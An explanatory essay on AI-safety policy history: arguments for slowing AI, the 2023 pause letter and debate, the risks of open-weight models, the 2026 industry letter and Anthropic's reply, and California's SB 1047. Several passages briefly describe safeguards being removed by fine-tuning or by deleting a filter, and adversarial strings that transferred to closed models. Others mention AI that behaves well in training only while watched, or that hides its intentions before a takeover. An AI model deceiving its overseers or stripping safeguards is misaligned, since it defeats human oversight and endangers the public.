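In a more complicated model, Grace found that working on safety could be the best choice even against a rival determined to race. She gave an example in which unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival does no safety work. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning the race. But half of this safety work also protects the rival's AI, and that protection is worth more to the player than the lost chance of winning.

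Grace argued that countries could coordinate without a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and governments that understood the danger of AI would have a similar reason to avoid it. If China were the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down.

Grace also addressed the worry that campaigning would alienate researchers. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, so she thought many might welcome caution. She denied that any of them had a right to endanger everyone else. If campaigning by safety people would still seem like a betrayal, she suggested, others could do it. She did not find the public hard to convince, and had explained the risk to many Uber drivers and once to her therapist.

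She thought even a delay of a year or two would be valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change as quickly as it did about covid in February 2020. She was not worried that regulators might understand little about AI, because clumsy regulation usually slows things down, which was the aim. But clumsy rules may mainly slow the companies that obey them and let rivals get ahead, which was the original worry.

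Grace was unsure about one objection, that rapid progress now might be safer if it prevented a sudden jump later or gave safety researchers better models to study. Her overall support for slowing AI was only tentative.

### Three different demands

The public argument over a pause began in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm. It did not ask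 companies to withdraw existing products or stop other AI research.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk, several DeepMind researchers, and Connor Leahy, the former student who had decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the prominent signatories. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

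The institute was now asking for far more than it had in 2017. It quoted the Asilomar principle about care and resources, and wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening" and that the laboratories had spent recent months in an out-of-control race. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review and limits on computing growth might be important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now." The institute still held the Asilomar principle, but it no longer trusted the companies to follow it voluntarily.

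Yudkowsky refused to sign. In TIME he wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the signatories were "asking for too little to solve it". He thought making superhuman AI safe might easily take thirty years, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy a cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one, even at some risk of nuclear war.

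Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. His opinion of half-measures had not changed. In a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, he had written that restraint by the leading laboratories would only delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide, and in 2023 he asked for something close to such a halt. He had been encouraged to hear that people outside the industry said "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first learned of the danger.

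The heads of the three leading laboratories did sign a third text, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its only sentence stated that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for licensing two weeks earlier, signed it with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped the text would open up discussion of the most severe risks.

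Unlike the first two texts, the last does not call for anyone to stop anything. A company could sign it and train a larger model the same day, as it could have done with the 2015 letter. Since 2015, however, the people building AI had become willing to say publicly that it might kill everyone.

### Present harms

The institute cited a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its letter. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the institute was spreading fear of imaginary "digital minds" and distracting people from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, and gathering power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their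 products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it also cared about present harms and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. It answered Mitchell's question by saying that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

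The second answer is reasonable, but the first is less so, because a pause on models above GPT-4 would not have affected the products people were already using. Still, Gebru and colleagues agreed with the institute on watermarking and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They also called the race a set of choices driven by profit, which is close to Grace's view that nothing about it is inevitable.

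### Would a pause make AI safer?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but none defended a simple six-month pause. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in detail against any pause. She argued first that a pause would harm safety research, which depends on trial and error. Researchers could only experiment on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She regarded the years before GPT-3 as a kind of natural pause, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and their theories were, in her view, mostly useless and sometimes misleading.

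Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than most supporters of a pause. Developers can read and edit the connections in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Training adjusts every weight in whatever direction improves the system's performance. She argued that this would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the AI earn good ratings. Other participants replied that an AI with different goals might still behave well because people had power over it, in which case its behaviour in training would reveal little about what it would do later.

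Belrose's other main objection was that computing power would build up during a pause. Existing proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years, a rate that multiplies it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. When the pause ended, companies could use all this extra capacity, which researchers call a hardware overhang, at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults.

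The objection is serious for a long pause but weak against the six-month pause proposed in the letter, because chips would improve by only about 15% in that time at the rate Belrose gave. Elmore, who wanted an indefinite pause, accepted that an overhang could be dangerous. She suggested that regulators could raise the permitted amount of computing power on a fixed schedule, or control chip production.

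Some participants wanted to save the pause for later, just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most useful models to study. If Western laboratories were two years ahead of China, they could stop for almost two years without losing the lead. Elmore objected that nobody knew at what point AI would become dangerous or how long it would take to win support for a pause, so advocates could not plan to have one ready at the right moment.

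### China and enforcement

The Future of Life Institute responded to fears that China would catch up by arguing that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building an uncontrollable system. But the institute admitted that six months was also too short for the safety measures it wanted. It hoped the pause would help create the political will for them. A pause long enough to complete the work would also give other countries time to catch up.

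Belrose did not think a worldwide pause was achievable, because each country would gain a great deal by staying out or cheating, and governments would disagree about how dangerous AI was. She argued that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would move elsewhere or work for illegal laboratories that rented computers abroad. Companies would exploit loopholes, for example by building models that were smaller than GPT-4 but more efficient. She also feared that the powers governments needed to enforce a pause everywhere would lead to permanent global tyranny.

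Elmore thought enforcement was feasible for now, because training a frontier model took enormous numbers of chips, nearly all of them from Nvidia, and only a few companies could afford it. David Manheim, another participant, cited the successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thought that most treaties did some good even when they fell short of their aims, and that none had led to global tyranny. But the debate persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

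Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might last much longer than intended. Several supposedly temporary bans had become permanent, and regulation had halted nuclear power plant construction for decades. He was willing to consider licensing instead.

Disagreements over a pause were mostly about facts. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and those who expected it to go badly mostly supported one. A government can negotiate a treaty and decline to sign it until China does, which weakens the objection that China would probably refuse.

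### Taking the case to the public

Elmore's main argument was tactical. She thought working behind the scenes had made sense while few other people took the subject seriously, but that ChatGPT had changed this. She had previously campaigned for animal welfare, where companies are more willing to deal with moderate groups because more radical ones are protesting outside. She also argued that "Pause AI" was a message people could understand, and that it put the burden on companies to show their products were safe.

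She relied heavily on opinion polls. In the week after the letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of US adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In August a poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI, and 76% worried that it might eventually threaten humanity's existence.

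After the polls, advocates no longer had to assume the public would dismiss them, but the polls were not evidence that many people would vote or march over AI. Grace had already written in 2022 that people seemed worried about AI but did not treat it as the world's most pressing problem. Regulation was more popular than a pause. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 70% wanted the government to regulate AI roughly as it regulates medicines.

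Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had founded PauseAI that spring. Elmore led small protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in the autumn and later ran PauseAI US. In 2024, Transformer reported, she said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The old fear of politicisation also persisted. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a mass movement would probably end up promoting misguided proposals, and PauseAI US was trying hard to appeal to both American parties.

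### After the letter

No laboratory paused. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and told Axios that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. But *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, which Axios published six months after the letter, credited the organisers with making it normal to express deep fears about AI.

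Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who had organised the letter, told Axios that he was now "pretty hopeful" about the British government's November summit on frontier AI. He considered it the best chance of "slowing down" AI and thought it essential for China to play a leading part. China already required approval for products such as chatbots, which he took as proof that governments could slow releases if they wanted to. He called the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for US legislation in 2024.

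Aguirre had changed his method more than his aim. The signatories had wanted governments to step in if the companies did not stop, which they had not. But a summit could at most begin to build institutions, so he accepted a slower and much less certain form of restraint. In October the institute joined Encode in an open letter calling for AI licensing in the United States. It returned to a stronger demand in 2025, when it called for a ban on superintelligence.

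## Open-weight models: from calls for limits to neutrality

While the Future of Life Institute was asking companies to stop training larger models, other advocates worried more about Meta giving its models away. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could download and alter. Several safety groups proposed rules that would have made such releases illegal or impractical. Three years later, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" about open weights, which may be accurate for 2026 but not for 2023.

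### Why open weights trouble advocates

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fix the model, withdraw it or cut off a customer. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues, gave the fullest early account of the danger.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that check the model's output. Anyone could disable the filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. Running the modified model is cheap. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the chips needed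 to run it rented for about $4 an hour. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models whose guardrails users have deliberately removed.

Open weights can expose closed models to attack. In 2023, researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

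Supporters of openness often point to open-source software, which is secure partly because so many people look for its flaws. Seger and colleagues accepted this about software, because attackers can usually find a flaw anyway, a patch normally fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. They thought AI models were different because nobody understands a large model's workings well enough to find the source of every fault, and most fixes are partial. Someone who wants a model's dangerous abilities also has no reason to install an update that removes them. The researchers tentatively concluded that publishing a highly capable model would help attackers more than publishing software does.

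Open-weight models are already causing some harm. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper reported that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models. They can run these models on their own devices, where no company will detect what they are doing.

### What advocates asked for

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. That autumn he argued on X with Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award and favoured open models. Hinton wrote, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," as quoted in Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*. LeCun replied that AI is meant to make people smarter and that he could not see how a weapon that wipes out cities was relevant.

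Hinton returned to the comparison in Toronto on 9 February 2024, saying that publishing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). He had not signed the pause letter because he thought the economic gains from AI were too large for anyone to slow it down. But according to a fuller account, IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he said that if governments wanted regulations, the most important one would be a rule against open-sourcing big models, though he did not say how big.

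Comparing open-weight models to nuclear weapons captures how hard it is to get dangerous things back once they are released, but it leaves out the models' benefits, such as translating documents and helping researchers study how models fail.

Seger and colleagues were more careful. They thought open-sourcing had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but they advised developers to assume that the next generation might be. They recommended that developers test what a model could do after fine-tuning before releasing it, and keep the weights private "at least initially" if the danger was too great. Researchers could still study the model through special access, and companies could pay people who found safety problems. Governments might need to enforce these practices through liability or licensing.

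This position is conditional, so a later change in recommendation need not mean a change in principle. Its forecast also held up reasonably well. The paper cited a 2023 Anthropic estimate that AI might substantially help people misuse biology within two to three years. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out such help.

Several groups wanted limits that would have applied to models already in circulation, or to ones only slightly better. They proposed choosing which models to regulate by size, by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, or by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

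| Group | Models covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Over 10²³ operations, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Duties that an open-weight developer could hardly meet |
| The Future Society | Over 10²³ operations or 68% on MMLU | The developer must be able to retract a released model |
| Center for AI Policy | Over 3 × 10²⁴ operations or 85% on MMLU | No open release |
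| PauseAI | Above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters | Approval before training |

Llama 2 shows how low some of these limits were. Meta trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. This is eight times the limit that the Center for AI Safety proposed to the US government, although the center said its rules would affect only a small fraction of AI development.

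Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the research group Palisade, had called for government action to stop the release of Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million. Nobody has shown that it caused damage anywhere near $1 billion. Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, advocates had reason to act before they had proof of harm, but a limit set this early would also have stopped much harmless work, including safety research.

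### The case for openness

At the end of October 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people eventually signed. The signatories included LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and AI ethics researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. They acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

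The signatories said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models, and they did not demand that companies release everything. Someone could have signed the statement and still accepted Seger's condition for withholding an unusually dangerous model.

Jeremy Howard, who had argued for releasing GPT-2, developed the point about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He reasoned that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people will need full access to it to remain competitive. Under a ban on publishing weights, rich organisations could still train their own models and unscrupulous ones could obtain weights through theft, bribery or blackmail, but everyone else would lack full access. The groups with access might become more powerful than any state, and Howard noted that large differences in power have historically led to violence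 and the subservience of whole societies.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he later proposed regulating deployment, meaning the use of a model in a product or service, instead of release. He pointed out that the biggest companies mostly sell access to their models and seldom release weights, so a law about release would spare them and burden their open competitors. Regulating deployment would reach a company that runs a dangerous service, but it offers little protection from a terrorist who downloads the weights and never registers as a business.

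Howard's argument about power also has the weakness that Bill Hibbard's 2016 reply pointed out in OpenAI's founding plan, which is that only a few users can afford enough computing power to compete. Seger and colleagues added that a company can gain influence by giving a model away, because outside programmers improve it for free and learn to work with the company's tools. They thought democratic control over developers' decisions would spread power more effectively. But people who download a model at least have a copy that no company or government can switch off.

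### Marginal risk

Much of the argument had compared open models with a world where dangerous information was hard to get. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed assessing a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 scam emails. Using templates and an ordinary chatbot, the criminal would fool 100 people. Using a newly released open model, the criminal fools 105. The model helped with all 105 frauds, but its marginal risk is the five additional ones, or fewer if email filters can learn to catch the new messages. If a model instead supplies the one missing step in making a virus, and neither a search engine nor a closed model would have supplied it, the marginal risk includes the entire outbreak.

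Kapoor and colleagues broke the assessment into six steps: describing the threat, estimating the risk without open models, examining existing defences, seeking evidence of the risk that open models add (the marginal risk), asking how easily defenders could respond to it, and stating the remaining uncertainties. They applied this test to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most of the studies had not done enough to establish the marginal risk. The added harm from open models was much clearer for fake sexual images.

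The framework improved the debate by specifying what evidence both sides should look for. But a missing comparison does not show that a model is safe. The baseline also moves with each release. If each of ten successive releases makes an attack 10% more effective, each increase looks minor, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as effective.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised President Biden on the question, reached a similar view. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models then available or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, develop ways to assess them and be ready to act.

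### Chinese models and American reversals

The 2023 proposals relied on American and European rules to control which powerful models the public could download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as the best OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, high enough that the Center for AI Policy's proposed rule would have forbidden an American company to publish the weights of such a model. By February the center had published a paper on how to balance open-source governance with competition from China.

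OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3. It might be slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI was doing what Seger had recommended, and it used a marginal-risk argument to justify the release. That argument is easier to make once a competitor has released a model almost as strong.

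Meta moved the other way. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", but a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had been the main American champion of open weights, and Chinese companies now led in open-weight models.

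Developers had also found a safeguard that was harder to remove. They could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that users would have less knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text that could help with biological weapons. The models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

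### How far behind are open models?

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability matters because defenders can use it to prepare. Estimates of its length vary with the method.

| Date | Source | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Several separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | An index combining many benchmarks | About 3 months |
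| July 2026 | Dario Amodei | Own judgement of Chinese models | A few months |
| August 2026 | Scott Alexander | Own judgement of the best open-weight model | About 6 months |

Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic that training on American models' outputs could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but he cited no measurement. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the gap had stayed at about six months for several years, also without citing a measurement.

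Benchmark scores may overstate open models' abilities if their developers concentrate on popular tests. All such comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have not released to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026. Open models are therefore further behind the frontier than they are behind the products on sale.

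### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, nearly matched the best American models. US officials considered restricting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suggested that the extra scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

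Two days later much of the industry answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. He credited Microsoft with organising the letter, while other accounts credit Nvidia. The companies argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

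OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend. OpenAI's position changed less than this sudden reversal suggests. It already had an open-weight model, and its spokesperson had told Axios on 22 July that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for testing models, which the letter does not rule out. Signing also had little downside for OpenAI and Google because, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out, both still depended on selling closed models.

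Many other signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies rent out those chips. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the discussion. Some supporters had more personal concerns. Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain and had signed Mozilla's statement, argued in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that recent restrictions by Anthropic and the US government had shown how easily they could limit other people's access to AI. Businesses and governments were now looking for AI that nobody else could shut off.

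### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Dario Amodei explained why in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Published weights had little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models might be riskier here, but stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate businesses.

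Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too.

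In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick criticised Anthropic for opposing a ban while seeking to outlaw the conditions that make good open models possible. He argued that if safety tests can catch a dangerous model, it doesn't matter whether its developer used distillation, so a crackdown on distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also found the complaint about distillation hypocritical from a company that had trained its own models on pirated books. He warned that mandatory tests could become box-checking that only large companies can afford. In response to Amodei's doubts about defence, the article cited the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny gets flaws fixed faster.

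Masnick is right that Anthropic would benefit from a crackdown, but in his argument about distillation he overlooks Amodei's main fear. A safety test before release does nothing about a model that the Chinese army uses in secret, but making that model harder to build might help. Amodei also wanted to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which would reduce the burden of testing. Seger and colleagues had explained in 2023 why the comparison with software may fail, and Masnick did not answer them.

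Amodei's equal treatment of open and closed models would be harder on open ones in practice. If an open and a closed model could both help make a dangerous virus, the closed model's seller could add filters, monitor its customers and pass the test, but the open model's developer could not rely on filters that users will delete. A strict test could therefore block many of the strongest open models without an explicit ban. Alexander found Amodei's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

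The statement is consistent with Amodei's earlier warnings about misuse. The Next Web observed that Anthropic's position had stayed the same while its rivals changed theirs over a weekend.

### Alexander's case for neutrality

Alexander's August essay explains why someone who expects open weights to cause serious harm might still not campaign against them. He thinks open weights are probably unsustainable in the long term, but he would rather wait for events to show this than spend political capital on a ban.

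He starts with loss of control. He argues that closed models are not safe either, because nobody yet knows how to align AI, and that banning open models would not fix that. If companies do learn to align their models, he expects them to have about six months before open models catch up, which aligned AIs could use to warn people and prepare defences. Like Bostrom's 2016 argument for secrecy, this depends on the companies using their lead for safety. By Epoch AI's 2025 index, that lead would also be only about three months.

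Misuse worries Alexander more. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He therefore thinks advocates should push for early action only when a first small disaster would come too late to serve as a warning. Superintelligence meets this condition because a clever AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it because, although hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

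He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He writes that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

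Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempted attack while AI is only slightly helpful. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and that AI takes a year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it made attempts six times as frequent, the chance of none that year would fall to e^(−3), or about 5%.

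But an attempted attack does not always serve as a warning. If the typical attack kills nobody, doubling its effectiveness still gives zero deaths, and investigators might not learn that AI was involved. The median is also a poor guide to the rare attack that could kill thousands, which is what advocates fear. Alexander's stronger reply is that hacking alone should alarm governments before bioterrorism becomes catastrophic. Hacking is common, and its victims usually find out eventually.

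The essay hardly addresses a problem that would remain even if the alarm came in time. A panicked government can ban the next release, but it cannot recall copies of the last one, and an American ban would not stop a Chinese company from publishing another model. Waiting works best if the first model to cause a disaster is still far too weak to cause the worst kind of disaster.

Alexander's political argument is more persuasive. The coalition for open weights is large and certain that it is right, so he thinks advocates who fought it would use up all their goodwill and still lose. Some people in AI safety already blamed their own side's hostility to open source for helping to turn accelerationism from a group of anonymous posters into an organised political force. Alexander also grants that open models might let people own the AI they depend on instead of using it on a company's terms, and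 he thinks defenders of open models deserve a chance to prove him wrong about the danger. He adds that advocates can still support good policies that happen to harm open weights, if they openly admit the harm.

He wrote that nobody had admitted to leading the opposition, but there were public opponents. The policy writer Dean Ball had made a case against open weights, fearing that free models would destroy the investment needed to advance the frontier. In July, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that customers will keep paying for the frontier if it remains valuable. Some safety advocates also continued to warn about misuse. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that training a model to behave well offers little protection once users can retrain it, and that many open-weight developers add few safeguards to begin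 with.

### Halting the frontier without banning open weights

Even advocates who want to stop frontier development altogether can leave open weights unrestricted. Open and closed frontier models both require an enormous training run in a data centre full of specialised chips. A limit on such runs would stop both the next Claude and the next Kimi, whether or not their makers planned to release the weights. People could keep using existing models without restarting the race, because downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train its successor.

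This separates two demands that the 2023 proposals had often combined. It does little about misuse, because models already in circulation would keep any dangerous abilities they had. Users could also improve those models by fine-tuning them or connecting them to better tools, both of which need far less computing power than the original training.

Regulators would also have to keep lowering a limit on computation, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models without exceeding it. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and only about $450,000 by September 2022. Cheaper chips accounted for some of this fall and more efficient algorithms for the rest. As the limit fell, it might eventually apply to the small open-weight developers whom the policy was supposed to leave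 alone.

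## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. It would have let companies train models of any size but made them responsible for the dangers. The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener.

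### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model also became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the 10²⁶ threshold was about ten times the computation used to train any existing model.

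Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan that explained how the developer would test for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm of similar gravity. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person.

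The developer would have to publish the plan, with redactions, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

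The central duty was reasonable care, the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. A court would consider how good a developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Harm alone would not put the developer at fault. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

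SB 1047 counted a harm as critical only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed that February.

The shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so nobody who had downloaded a model would have lost it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, nevertheless warned in a letter that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But companies that sell access to closed models can already cut off that access.

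The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. Developers would decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state could take them to court if it disagreed.

### Supporters and opponents

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they help write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Hinton called it a "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it.

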